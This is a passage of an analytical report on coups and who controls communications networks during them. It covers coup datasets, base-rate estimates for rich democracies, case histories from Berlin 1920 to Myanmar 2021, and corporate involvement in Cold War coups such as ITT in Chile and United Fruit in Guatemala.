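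Scholars can predict coups moderately well from political and economic conditions. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), an IMF paper, reports that its model gave high probabilities to most of the coups of 2020–23, which were not used to build it. If these conditions already identify most of the countries at risk, they leave less for network ownership to explain about where coups happen. Ownership could still affect which attempts succeed, or matter in countries where those conditions are absent. *State Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, defines a fragile state by how strongly its economy or politics responds to shocks. By that definition, a sudden loss of satellite service might bring down the government of a fragile state but only inconvenience a government elsewhere.

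### Leaders who seize power from office

Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidates. Adding them back would make self-coups about 10% of the total, but this is probably an undercount, because most of the 14 lists they started from were not compiled to find self-coups. Slow executive aggrandizement is missing from all of these datasets because it has no specific start date.

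Some recent self-coups failed quickly. Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, tried to dissolve Congress in December 2022, but the army and the constitutional court refused to go along. Two years later, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and lifted it within hours, after the National Assembly voted against it. Both men held their country's highest office but could not get enough people to obey them.

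Elected leaders who weaken democracy gradually have done better. Svolik finds that since the end of the Cold War, incumbents have overtaken soldiers as the most common cause of democratic breakdown, which agrees with Bermeo's account of the same period. The exact share of breakdowns attributed to incumbents depends on when a scholar decides that a weakened democracy has ceased to be one, which is harder to judge than the date of a coup.

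These findings make coups led by the ruler the more pressing concern for democracies. The two recent events in rich democracies that came closest to a coup, in Washington and Seoul, both involved a sitting president.

The datasets are a much weaker guide to the owner-led route. Powell and Thyne exclude owners who act without a state insider, and the Cline Center would probably classify such a case as a dissident coup, which would make it hard to distinguish from an attempt by a former minister. Still, journalists are unlikely to have missed a company taking over a large modern state, so such takeovers are probably rare, though it is less certain that failed or partial ones are.

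### A base rate for rich democracies

Worldwide, there were 491 coup attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, a rate of about 4% per country per year. The rate for successful coups was about 2%. These averages are of little use for France or Canada. For such countries, estimates usually start from the fact that no successful coup has occurred, and the question is how much risk that record can rule out.

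Twenty countries could reasonably be counted as rich, long-established democracies: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Iceland. From 1950 to 2025 they provide 20 × 76 = 1,520 country-years. This total is slightly too high because Japan, for example, was under occupation until 1952.

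If the chance of a successful coup is p in every country and every year, the chance of seeing none in N country-years is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With N at about 1,500, the bound is 0.2% a year. For one country over twenty years, the bound is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%.

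The true risk could be far below this bound. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives 1/(N + 2), or about 0.07% a year and 1.3% over twenty years. But the bound also shows how little a record with no successful coups can rule out. If twenty countries each had a risk of 0.2% a year, there would be a 55% chance of at least one successful coup among them in the next twenty years.

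The count of zero successful coups is itself open to argument. In May 1958 French officers and settlers seized control in Algiers, and the army threatened to move on Paris. Under that pressure, parliament legally voted Charles de Gaulle into office. If this counts as a successful coup, the count rises from zero to one, and the bound rises to about 0.3% a year, or 6% over twenty years.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the list includes only countries already known to have stayed democratic. An observer in 1970 might have included Chile and Uruguay, which had long democratic traditions and middling incomes. Both lost their democracies in 1973. A strict enough income threshold excludes them, but choosing it after seeing the result makes the record look better than it was.

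The calculation also assumes that p is the same in 1955 and 2035. For most of those 76 years no private company ran a global satellite network, and none had an AI system that could do much of a civil servant's work. If these technologies change the risk, the earlier decades are weak evidence of its new level. Using only the last five years leaves 100 country-years, and the bound becomes 3% a year, or about 46% over twenty years. The higher bound means only that five quiet years are too few to rule out a large increase in risk, not that a coup should be expected. Anyone who thinks the risk is still tiny has to rely on the older record, and so has to argue that what protected these countries, such as armies that obey civilians, still works.

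The bound covers only coups against a sitting government. The count would stay at zero even if a president stayed in office illegally or weakened the courts over ten years.

### What the datasets do not record

The current Cline dataset has 29 variables. *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* describes an earlier version with columns for the date, the country and whether the event was a coup, an attempt or a conspiracy. The center also records the type of plotters, the fate of the leader and whether a foreign government took part, but not which government, even for coups backed by the CIA. None of the main datasets records who owned the communications networks, whether a supplier cut or maintained service, or whether a company helped either side.

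The missing information would be hard to recover from the sources scholars used. The New York Times accounts for 77% of the sources Powell and Thyne list, and a newspaper report of a coup in 1965 usually names the colonel and the palace but seldom mentions what the telephone company did that night. Powell and Thyne tested whether unverifiable events clustered by region or period and found no significant pattern. That result is reassuring about coups missing from the dataset, but the test did not cover details missing from the coups it records.

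The rarity of coups would limit the analysis even with perfect records. Suppose that 4% of country-years have an attempt and that dependence on one private network doubles this to 8%. A simple comparison would need about 550 country-years with such dependence and 550 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That might be feasible within a decade or so. If the starting risk is one in 1,500, as it might be for successful coups in rich democracies, detecting a doubling would take about 35,000 country-years in each group. Twenty countries would need about 3,500 years to provide enough data for both groups. Clustering increases the amount of data needed, because five attempts in one unstable country provide less information than five attempts in separate countries.

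Selection is harder to fix by collecting more data. Plotters risk prison or death, and *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that they act only with some assurance of success. The recorded success rate therefore covers only the plots that looked promising enough to try. For example, ten attempts with a 50% chance each would produce five successful coups on average. If a new technology raised those chances to 60% and also made ten weaker plots worth trying, with a 40% chance each, the expected number of successful coups would double to ten, but the success rate would still be 50%.

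A government with poor cables and an insurgency has the most reason to buy satellite service, and it is also more likely to face a coup. Comparing coup rates in countries with and without Starlink could therefore make Starlink look dangerous when war was causing both its adoption and the coups.

Researchers could still study private control statistically if they coded new variables, as they did with coup-proofing once someone had coded which rulers kept rival armed forces. For each country-year, they would need to record who operated the networks and computing services that the government and army relied on, how much of the traffic each operator carried, and how quickly a substitute could take over. For each coup and self-coup, they would record which services went down and when, who gave the order, whether the operator complied, and whether it had had dealings with the plotters beforehand.

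The sample should include failed attempts, known conspiracies and similar country-years in which nothing happened, because researchers cannot learn what raises the chance of a coup from successful coups alone. They should code what the operator did without knowing how the event ended, since people who know that a coup succeeded tend to see every outage as part of the plan. The most informative cases would be ones where access changed for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a cable break or satellite fault shortly before an attempt. These cases will be rare, and for now much of the evidence on what operators did has to come from individual coups.

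## Case histories: who controlled communications during coups

The datasets omit who owned the network, who tried to control it, what its owners and staff did, and how much that mattered. Historians, reporters and courts have recorded these details for a few coups, and the records are unusually good for six between 1920 and 2021.

| Coup | Who owned the networks | Who tried to control them | What owners and staff did | Likely effect on the outcome |
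| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 1920 (failed) | State telegraph, private newspapers | Rebel troops | Clerks and printers refused to work for the rebels | Large, as part of a general strike |
| Algiers, 1961 (failed) | State radio, soldiers' own receivers | Rebel generals in Algiers | Radio from France carried the president's order to disobey | Probably large |
| Soviet Union, 1991 (failed) | State television and telephones, a cooperative's e-mail network | The plotters, who overlooked e-mail | The cooperative's staff spread banned news | Small for e-mail, larger for telephones |
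| Venezuela, 2002 (failed) | Mostly private television | The government, then the plotters' allies | Owners backed the opposition and ignored counter-protests | Large before the coup, small after it |
| Turkey, 2016 (failed) | State and private television, mostly private mobile networks | Rebel soldiers | Private channels put the president on air | Probably large |
| Myanmar, 2021 (succeeded) | Two foreign companies, a state-backed operator and an army joint venture | The army | The foreign companies complied, sometimes under protest | Small on the day, larger afterwards |

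### Berlin and Algiers: state networks that the plotters could not use

On March 13, 1920, troops under General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, as chancellor. The elected government fled. Kapp had machine guns at the main intersections but could not get his manifesto printed. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies at Swarthmore College, his press chief had vanished and the press offices could not find typists or typewriters. When troops occupied two pro-government newspapers, every printer in Berlin walked out within an hour.

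Clerks at the Berlin post office refused to take Kapp's orders about telegrams. It is unclear who ran the telegraph after that, because one passage in the database describes the rebels censoring messages and another describes the clerks as in charge. The telephones kept working, and news of a general strike spread without newspapers. The central bank also refused to pay the rebels, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*. Kapp's own representatives would not take the money by force, saying they were not "official bank robbers".

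Kapp gave up on March 17. A Berlin battalion had mutinied the night before, and the security police had changed sides that morning. Some army units elsewhere had been waiting to see who would win, as the coordination model would predict, and had watched Kapp get nothing done for days. But the telegraph clerks were a small part of a strike that also stopped trains, gas and electricity, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the other strikers. Historians disagree about whether the strike was the main cause. Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch* contrasts Richard Watt, who credits the strike and Kapp's incompetence, with Chris Harman, who emphasizes workers taking up arms.

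In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. They controlled the local radio station, where General Maurice Challe announced that the army would keep Algeria French. But many conscripts owned battery-powered transistor radios that could pick up broadcasts from France. *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, a study of radio's place in the war, notes that both sides addressed the soldiers directly. De Gaulle spoke on April 23 and ordered them to disobey the generals, according to a timeline at the Marxists Internet Archive.

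Most loyal conscripts then stayed in their barracks. Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter planes out of Algeria, and others pretended their aircraft had broken down, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. The revolt collapsed within days. De Gaulle's speech was a nearly ideal case of common knowledge, since men in the same barracks heard it together. But the conscripts also had little wish to prolong the war, and many senior officers had avoided taking sides.

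Three years earlier, in May 1958, rebels in Algiers occupied the same radio station's studios, and the crisis ended with their preferred leader, de Gaulle, in office. Radios were more common by 1961, but the larger difference was probably that a popular president had replaced a weak coalition in Paris. A broadcast from France could not have done much in 1958 without a speaker whom the soldiers would obey.

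### Moscow and Turkey: channels that stayed open

The Soviet officials who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 took over television, banned newspapers and jammed radio stations. They left most telephone lines working, so Relcom, an e-mail network run by a cooperative called Demos, kept running. Press, in *Relcom, An Appropriate Technology Network*, counts 391 member organizations in 70 cities, most of them using personal computers and dial-up connections. Demos took no government money, but it was only partly independent of the state. It used state telephone lines, and according to Slate's *The 1991 Soviet Internet Helped Stop a Coup* (2016), the core of the network was in a state nuclear research institute.

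Supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, carried his decrees to Demos by hand, and the staff sent them out. They also distributed reports from banned news agencies and relayed news between cities. Traffic peaked at 13,159 messages on August 21, more than twice the usual volume. The KGB's headquarters were less than a mile away, and in the first days its officers could have stopped the network by unplugging one computer. One Demos employee thought the plotters did not regard e-mail as mass media. She and her colleagues later wondered whether the KGB had been waiting to see who would win.

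An anniversary article, *How e-mail helped Yeltsin outfox 1991 coup plot* (2011), argues that Yeltsin's gamble paid off only because people heard about it, and gives e-mail too much of the credit. On the first day, state television's evening news showed Yeltsin on a tank to many millions of viewers. His staff could also telephone regional officials and army commanders, but they had no reliable line for their portable computer in the parliament building. Press, who sent summaries of American news to Demos during the coup, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that much of the traffic was "emotional support". Relcom probably mattered most in provincial cities, where officials and journalists had few other sources. In Moscow, the coup failed mainly because army and KGB units would not storm the parliament.

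The Turkish officers who attempted a coup on July 15, 2016, also concentrated on state television. Shortly after midnight they forced a presenter at the state broadcaster, TRT, to read a statement that the military had taken power. Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım had already telephoned NTV, a private channel, and described the events as an attempt by part of the army. Minutes after the TRT statement, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call, on a phone that the presenter held up to the camera. He called on people to go into the streets, and crowds did so in Istanbul and Ankara.

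CNN Türk belonged to Aydın Doğan. The tax authorities had imposed enormous fines on his company in 2009 after his newspapers criticized the government, but his journalists still put President Erdoğan on air. Soldiers later landed at the company's headquarters by helicopter and briefly took the channel off the air, but it had already broadcast Erdoğan's appeal, and other private channels were repeating it. Rebel soldiers also attacked the state satellite operator, Türksat, but failed to stop the private broadcasts.

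Both sides used the mobile networks that night, and the plotters coordinated in a WhatsApp group. The call was valuable because it proved that Erdoğan was free, which a written message could not have done. It reached officers when most of the senior command had not joined the plot. If the chief of the general staff had supported the coup instead of being held prisoner by the plotters, an appeal on a private channel might have led only to a larger massacre.

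### Venezuela 2002: private television on the side of a coup

Venezuela's coup of April 2002 is the closest precedent for a coup backed by the owners of a communications system. *Venezuela, April 2002* (Cannon, 2004) describes how the main union confederation and Fedecámaras, the national business federation, led a campaign of strikes and marches against President Hugo Chávez. Almost all private media supported the campaign. On April 11 the organizers redirected a huge march toward the presidential palace, where gunfire killed up to 20 people from both camps. Officers detained Chávez that night, and Pedro Carmona, the head of Fedecámaras, became president. Chávez was back in the palace early on April 14.

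Besides reporting on the campaign against Chávez, the stations repeatedly broadcast the opposition's calls for civil disobedience, according to a report on press freedom held by Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document library. Military Wiki's *2002 Venezuelan coup d'état attempt*, a weak source, says that opposition leaders gathered at Gustavo Cisneros's channel Venevisión after the march and appealed to the armed forces to intervene. It also alleges that Venevisión edited footage of Chávez supporters firing from a bridge to make it look like they were ambushing the marchers.

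It is still disputed who fired first. The footage of the shootings still mattered, because the opposition's later report to the National Assembly said the killings had left the armed forces no choice but to seek Chávez's resignation. If the footage helped persuade officers, television's largest contribution to the coup came in the hours before he fell.

The government had tried to control television too. During the shootings, Chávez ordered every channel to carry his speech. When several stations split their screens to show the violence beside him, the government cut their signals. Caracas Chronicles' *The Untold Story of Venezuela's 2002 April Crisis* (2004), written from the opposition's side, stresses this shutdown but also accuses the stations of conspiring afterwards to suppress the news of Chávez's return.

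Chávez's opponents took the state channel off the air on the night of April 11, 2002, while he was still in the palace. On April 13 his supporters filled the streets of Caracas while the private channels broadcast soap operas and cartoons. Beasley-Murray (2002), who was in the city, wrote that the networks acknowledged the protests only in the final moments, when they had to. Andrés Izarra, a journalist at one of the channels, told investigators that ignoring the protests was deliberate policy. According to Refworld's report, media owners reportedly met Carmona on April 13.

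Station managers said instead that the streets were too dangerous for their crews, and Cisneros denied any part in a plot. The danger was real. CPJ's *Journalists remain at risk* (2002), a statement by the Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that crowds surrounded three private channels at about 7 p.m. on April 13, broke windows at Radio Caracas Televisión and led it to evacuate most of its staff that night. These attacks explain the last hours of the blackout better than the earlier ones. Fear for reporters also doesn't explain why studio presenters said so little about events that foreign networks were covering. But Izarra, who later became Chávez's information minister, was hardly a neutral witness.

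Scholars and politicians have argued over whether this was a coup. The National Assembly produced two contradictory reports. In one, the opposition argued that Chávez appeared to have resigned, which left a "constitutional power vacuum" for the army to fill. In the other, the government replied that he was a prisoner and could not have resigned freely, and that the vice-president should have taken over in any case. Cannon draws on the political scientist Juan Carlos Rey, who accepts that Chávez's authoritarian tendencies had made his opponents desperate but has no doubt that they carried out a coup. Rey has the better argument. The events also meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, since officers illegally removed the chief executive.

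Rey also thinks that the armed forces, not Carmona, were in charge throughout. This limits the case as evidence about the owner-led route. Television owners helped create the conditions for a coup and then protected it, but generals made the arrest and no station owner took office.

The blackout did not protect Carmona's government for long. Carmona dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court by decree, which alienated the unions, several parties and much of the army. A paratroop base west of Caracas refused to recognize him. Chávez's ministers gave foreign television networks their side of the story, according to the documentary transcribed in Democracy Now!'s *How to Overthrow a Government Pt 2*. People in the poor districts passed on the news by telephone. The blackout mainly misled the middle-class viewers who might have come out to defend Carmona.

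Having many suppliers makes a blackout unlikely only if they choose sides independently. The main Venezuelan channels had different owners, but the owners had a common enemy and acted almost in unison.

### Myanmar 2021: compliance at gunpoint

Before dawn on February 1, 2021, as Myanmar's army seized power, soldiers with rifles and wire cutters entered data centers in several cities and ordered technicians to switch off the internet. Some soldiers cut cables without knowing what they were cutting, according to Deccan Herald's *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters*. An industry source told Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2021), that firms had to obey because soldiers could otherwise "just come in with guns and cut the wires".

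Four mobile operators served Myanmar. MPT was state-backed, and Mytel was a joint venture between the army and a Vietnamese military company. The other two were foreign companies, Ooredoo from Qatar and Telenor from Norway. Telenor had 18 million customers in a population of 54 million. The Norwegian state owns most of Telenor, so it was private only in the sense that Myanmar's government did not own it.

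At first Telenor tried to be open about the army's demands. Its public log has 12 entries for the first two weeks, including a forced national shutdown and orders to block Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. On February 14 it announced that it could no longer disclose the orders, and it later cited the safety of its staff. It protested in March when mobile data went down across the country. When executives at Telenor and Ooredoo objected, officials warned them that their companies could lose their licenses.

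Although Telenor protested, it has admitted that it never said no to the junta, Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026) report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*. The company handed over customers' names, call logs and last known locations, and internal documents show that it knew this put them in danger. One customer was Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament. The army arrested him a few weeks after Telenor supplied his data, and later hanged him.

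Telenor decided to leave in July 2021 and agreed to sell its business to the Lebanese firm M1 Group for $105 million. NDTV reported that its chief executive, Sigve Brekke, cited staff safety, regulation and compliance as the reasons. Telenor later explained that staying would have meant activating interception equipment in breach of sanctions. It had not activated the equipment by February 2022, and it completed the sale that March.

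By leaving Myanmar, Telenor avoided operating the equipment itself, but it did little to protect its customers. The business kept their call records after the sale, and Norwegian police say the sale also transferred "sanctioned surveillance equipment". Global Voices' *Technology a problem or a solution in Myanmar's revolution* (2022) warned that the deal would put 75% of the telecom sector under the control of the military and its affiliates. The Myanmar Internet Project has since found Chinese-made firewall technology in the networks of all the main operators, including Telenor's former business.

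In September 2026 police searched Telenor's headquarters and charged the company with suspected complicity in crimes against humanity, a step that in Norway comes before any indictment. The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026) quotes Telenor's defense that employees risked prison, torture or death and that it "had no real choice". That month a Norwegian court agreed to hear a class action for 1,253 former customers, and Telenor appealed in October. Given the threat to its staff, it is hard to expect Telenor to have refused immediately in Myanmar. The threat is a weaker defense for decisions that managers in Norway could have made before the coup, such as how much data to keep. Telenor had already warned publicly in December 2020 that the authorities wanted direct access to its systems.

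The raids on data centers probably mattered little to the coup's success. The commander-in-chief led it, the army stayed united and its soldiers arrested the civilian leaders within hours. Most internet service came back the same day. The army needed the networks more in the following weeks, when millions of people protested. International Crisis Group's *Myanmar's Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021) finds that blocking websites and cutting service at night had little effect. The near-total shutdown that began in March did make protests harder to organize, but at a huge economic cost.

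Facebook removed the army's pages and banned it from the platform. Facebook had about 27 million users in Myanmar, so the ban badly damaged the army's ability to reach the public. The company could do this because the people who made the decision were in another country. Telenor's managers were abroad too, but its technicians, masts and license were in Myanmar.

### Open channels, reachable staff and friendly owners

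In all five failed coups, the plotters captured or silenced some channels while others stayed open. But a coup can succeed without controlling every network. People in Myanmar had internet access for much of February 2021 and used it to organize enormous protests, yet the army kept power. An open channel helps a government only if someone with authority uses it and some of the armed forces are willing to listen. De Gaulle and Erdoğan met both conditions, whereas Myanmar's civilian leaders were in detention and the army did not split.

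Private ownership has no consistent effect either. Private broadcasters helped an elected president in Turkey and helped to remove one in Venezuela. Ownership seems to matter less than whether plotters could reach the operator's staff, as the difference between Telenor and Facebook suggests. Owners and employees can also disagree. Izarra resigned over the blackout his employers ordered, but his resignation alone did not get the protests broadcast. The Berlin printers were able to stop the newspapers because they all left together.

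### Chosen cases and winners' histories

These six coups are a poor sample. About half of all coup attempts succeed, but five of these six failed. The sample is skewed largely because historians write more about communications when a broadcast seems to have saved a government, and few people have studied the role of telephone exchanges in coups that succeeded quickly.

This selection alone could produce the pattern of open channels. If at least one important channel stays open in 90% of coups, whether they succeed or fail, the chance of finding one in all five failures is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Testing whether open channels affect the outcome would require knowing how often channels stayed open in successful coups.

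The surviving accounts are biased. According to a study of the 1961 revolt in Small Wars Journal, de Gaulle and his supporters belittled the rebel officers from the start, and later writers presented the revolt as a test that the new republic had passed. The story that one speech defeated an army fits that version well. Relcom's history comes largely from its own staff and from Press, their friend and correspondent.

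*Abril memorias de un golpe*, published by Chávez's government, treats newspaper praise for Carmona and the television owners on the day before the coup as a sign of conspiracy. Carmona was leading a national strike at the time, so the attention is weak evidence. The government later cited the events of April 2002 when it refused to renew Radio Caracas Televisión's license in 2007. Erdoğan's government closed more than a hundred media outlets within weeks of the Turkish coup attempt, which left fewer journalists to question the official account of that night.

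In Myanmar the coup's winners have said little, and most of the evidence comes from exiles, leaked documents and lawsuits. It shows more about what Telenor handed over than about why the army's officers stayed united, and their unity probably decided the outcome. For the other coups too, the most useful missing evidence is when commanders chose sides. If a colonel chose the government's side an hour before the president's broadcast, the broadcast did not persuade him, even if he later told an interviewer that it had.

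## Archives and market data: companies that sponsored, supplied or attempted seizures of power

Venezuela's television owners left little evidence of what they expected to gain from the 2002 coup. The evidence is much better for some Cold War coups, because the US government later released dated documents on its secret decisions and the companies with property at stake had shares that traded daily.

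### Share prices and secret decisions

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, combined archival records with market data. They found five countries where the government had expropriated a listed foreign company, the CIA had tried to overthrow that government, and the planning documents are now public. From the documents they identified 22 secret events between 1952 and 1973, nearly all of them decisions to approve, fund or call off an operation. They then compared the companies' share prices after each event with the prices expected from movements in the wider market.

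They found that a company that had lost property equal to its whole market value could expect its shares to gain an extra 9.4% within four days of an approval, and 13.4% within sixteen. The companies studied had lost property worth an average of 17.9% of their market value, so their shares gained only about 1.6% in four days. United Fruit, an American banana company, had lost about 15% in Guatemala. Its four-day gain was 2.4%, or roughly $13 million on a market value of about $530 million.

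If investors had written off the lost property and expected a successful coup to return all of it, the gain of 9.4 cents for each lost dollar implies that the market's estimate of the chance of recovering it rose by about nine percentage points. The few traders who had heard of the approval presumably raised their estimates by more, since most investors knew nothing of it.

The share-price gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. When officials called an operation off, the shares of a fully expropriated company fell by 11.7%. The gains were larger on days when the New York Times had not mentioned the country and its leader together, so public news doesn't explain them. Similar companies with no property at stake gained nothing, and the effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues shifted the dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction.

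The results differ a lot by country. These are the gains for a company that had lost property equal to its whole value:

| Country | Secret events | Four-day gain after an approval | Total gain from the operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | 3 | 7.4% | 56.9% |
| Guatemala | 4 | 16.5% | 77.1% |
| Congo | 5 | 22.7% | 33.5% |
| Cuba | 6 | −1.4%, not significant | The operation failed |
| Chile | 4 | 1.7%, not significant | 14.1% |

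In the four countries where the government fell, roughly three quarters of the total gain came with the approvals, before the coup. Cuba may be an exception because many people already knew that an invasion was coming, or because traders expected it to fail. Chile's result may be weak because three of its four events were grants of money that, according to Senate investigators, were meant for opposition parties, newspapers and business groups, not for officers planning a coup.

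Somebody with inside knowledge evidently expected these companies to profit from a coup. Dube and colleagues cannot tell who was trading, and the buyer could have been a company director, a banker or an official. The prices also do not show that the companies caused the coups. The companies' shares had not been falling before the approvals, which counts against the idea that the CIA acted because the companies' losses were getting worse.

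The sample includes only companies that had lost property, so it can't show how often companies gain from coups in general. The method also requires a government to record its secret decisions and later publish them. If the owner of a network plotted alone, historians would have no such dates.

### ITT in Chile

In 1970 the International Telephone and Telegraph Company (ITT) owned 70% of the Chilean Telephone Company, according to *Chile: the balanced view*, a collection of articles on the period. Salvador Allende, the socialist candidate for president, intended to nationalize the telephone company. *ITT in Chile* describes it as one of ITT's biggest earners abroad, but ITT lost property in Chile worth only about 4% of its market value, while Anaconda, a copper company, lost property worth two thirds of its own.

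ITT wanted Salvador Allende to lose Chile's 1970 presidential election. That summer its chairman, Harold Geneen, offered the CIA money for the campaign of Jorge Alessandri, a conservative. The company later put the figure at $1 million. John McCone, a former CIA director then on ITT's board, had arranged the contact. The CIA refused the money but advised ITT on how to deliver it secretly, and at least $350,000 reached Alessandri's campaign, according to the Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a US Senate staff report. Other American companies gave about as much.

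It is not clear whether ITT or the CIA made the first move. In the memorandum *Chile*, Warren (1978), the head of the CIA's Latin America division, insists that ITT did, a version in which the CIA had an obvious interest. But the Church Committee reports that, shortly before McCone telephoned the agency, a CIA representative in Santiago had told ITT that Alessandri could use financial help and had suggested a way to get it to him.

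Dube and colleagues describe ITT's $1 million as an offer to overthrow Allende's government, but ITT made the offer before Allende was elected. ITT made another offer to Henry Kissinger's office in September, after Allende had come first in the popular vote but before Congress had confirmed him, and the assistant who received it never passed it on. Both offers were attempts to keep Allende out of office by secretly paying his opponents, not to pay for a military coup against a sitting president.

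In late September the US government asked the companies for help. William Broe, a senior CIA officer, proposed that American businesses try to cause an economic collapse in Chile by withholding credit and delaying spare parts. ITT's vice-president, Edward Gerrity, was unenthusiastic, and the other companies ITT contacted would not cooperate, according to *Chile: the balanced view*. One New York bank testified that it had made $5.4 million in credits available to Chilean government agencies in the last three months of the year.

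Gerrity is an imperfect witness. The CIA's internal memorandum *Text of Senate ITT Hearings 20, 21 and 22 March 1973* (1973) named him as one of ITT's two most evasive witnesses. But Broe, who had no reason to flatter ITT, also told the Senate that Gerrity had been negative about the plan.

The government went much further than ITT. On September 15 President Nixon ordered the CIA to stop Allende from taking office. According to *Intelligence Activities*, the record of a later U.S. Senate hearing, the agency contacted Chilean military and police officials 21 times between October 5 and 20 and gave three submachine guns to one group of officers. Another group killed the army's commander, General René Schneider, while trying to kidnap him. The plotting then collapsed and Allende became president.

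Over the next three years the United States spent about $8 million on covert action in Chile, cut off new economic aid and denied Chile credit. The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States was directly involved in the September 1973 coup, although the CIA had stayed in touch with officers planning it.

ITT ran most of Chile's telephones, but it offered the CIA money, and even that may not have mattered much. Kornbluh (2023), in *Kissinger and Chile*, concludes from declassified records that the Nixon White House listened to the big companies but did not give their interests priority. Kissinger mainly feared that a freely elected Marxist government would become a model for other countries, especially Italy. *On the US and the Overthrow of Allende* argues instead that corporate interests as a whole come first in American policy, but it too holds that the state designs and coordinates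 the strategy. Kornbluh has better evidence on Nixon's and Kissinger's motives because he relies on a memorandum that the White House had withheld from the Church Committee.

### United Fruit in Guatemala

Guatemalan President Jacobo Arbenz's 1952 land reform took land from United Fruit and offered about $600,000 in compensation. The figure was based on the low values the company had declared to reduce its taxes, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), and United Fruit demanded more. Two of its publicists, Thomas Corcoran and Edward Bernays, later boasted that they had promoted news stories about communism in Guatemala to persuade the US government to remove Arbenz.

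John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, both owned stock in the company. Dube and colleagues add that Allen Dulles had once sat on its board.

The CIA organized the overthrow of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz. It approved a first plan in August 1952, halted it in October, and approved another in December 1953. In June 1954 Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas invaded from Honduras with several hundred men, while unmarked planes attacked the capital and radio broadcasts spread rumors that the government was collapsing. His force was weak and began badly, but it won because the Guatemalan army stopped fighting and told Arbenz to resign. Castillo Armas later gave United Fruit its land back.

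Historians have gradually given United Fruit a smaller role in the coup against Arbenz, according to an essay on the History Cooperative website. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), the journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer called the company's role decisive. Richard Immerman, working from archives at about the same time, argued that American officials had mistaken a nationalist for a communist and did not need the company to persuade them. Piero Gleijeses later interviewed Arbenz's widow and Guatemalan communists, including the former Communist Party leader José Manuel Fortuny, who told him, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas." Gleijeses found that Arbenz did sympathize with the communists, and that Washington worried more about peasants organizing than about the company's land.

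Nicholas Cullather, whom the CIA hired to write its history of the operation, found that the agency had passed over one possible leader, Juan Córdova Cerna, because he was a lawyer for United Fruit. The planners evidently thought an open link with the company would discredit the new government.

The later historians have the stronger case, but they depend heavily on the government's files. The State Department's official volume, for example, relies mainly on records of the CIA's operations directorate, according to the department's *Sources for Foreign Relations, 1952–1954, Guatemala*. CIA officers had little reason to record a favor to a banana company, so their files are better evidence of who ran the operation than of what lobbyists had told ministers beforehand.

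Iran may be the clearest example of a company asking for a coup. Dube and colleagues cite an allegation by Kermit Roosevelt, a CIA officer, that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company proposed the original plan. But the British government owned most of the company, so it was not a purely private business.

### A private plot in Equatorial Guinea

Some private groups have tried to seize power without a state's soldiers. In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, planned to overthrow President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea and get rich from the country's oil. KSMU's *The Gang That Couldn't Coup Straight* (2006) summarizes the account of Adam Roberts, a journalist who wrote a book about the plot. Mann gathered about 100 soldiers, many of them veterans of wars in Angola and Iraq, and meant to fly them from South Africa and collect most of their weapons in Zimbabwe.

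Mann and some 70 men never reached Equatorial Guinea because Zimbabwe seized their plane and arrested them. Obiang's government detained an advance party of 15, led by Nick du Toit. According to Pambazuka, du Toit testified that the plotters wanted to install Severo Moto, an exiled politician. Amnesty International condemned the trial, so his testimony warrants some caution, but Africa Confidential's *Mercenary fandango* (2004) had already named Moto as the intended president.

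Mann spent more than five years in prison. Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, made a plea bargain in South Africa and promised to cooperate with investigators, as Business Day's *Plot highlights opaque world of African oil politics* (2005) reported.

Mann later claimed at his trial in Obiang's capital that the United States, South Africa and Spain had tacitly supported the plot, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *The EG Follies*. He had a strong motive to spread the blame. If he was telling the truth, the plot was not entirely private, but the support was not enough to get his plane through Zimbabwe. Powell and Thyne's dataset would exclude the plot either way, because mercenaries were to carry it out and it never became an open attempt.

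### Wagner's march on Moscow

The Wagner Group, a far more powerful private force, belonged to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin and fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. It depended heavily on the state. President Vladimir Putin later said the government had paid its fighters about 86 billion rubles, roughly $1 billion, in a single year.

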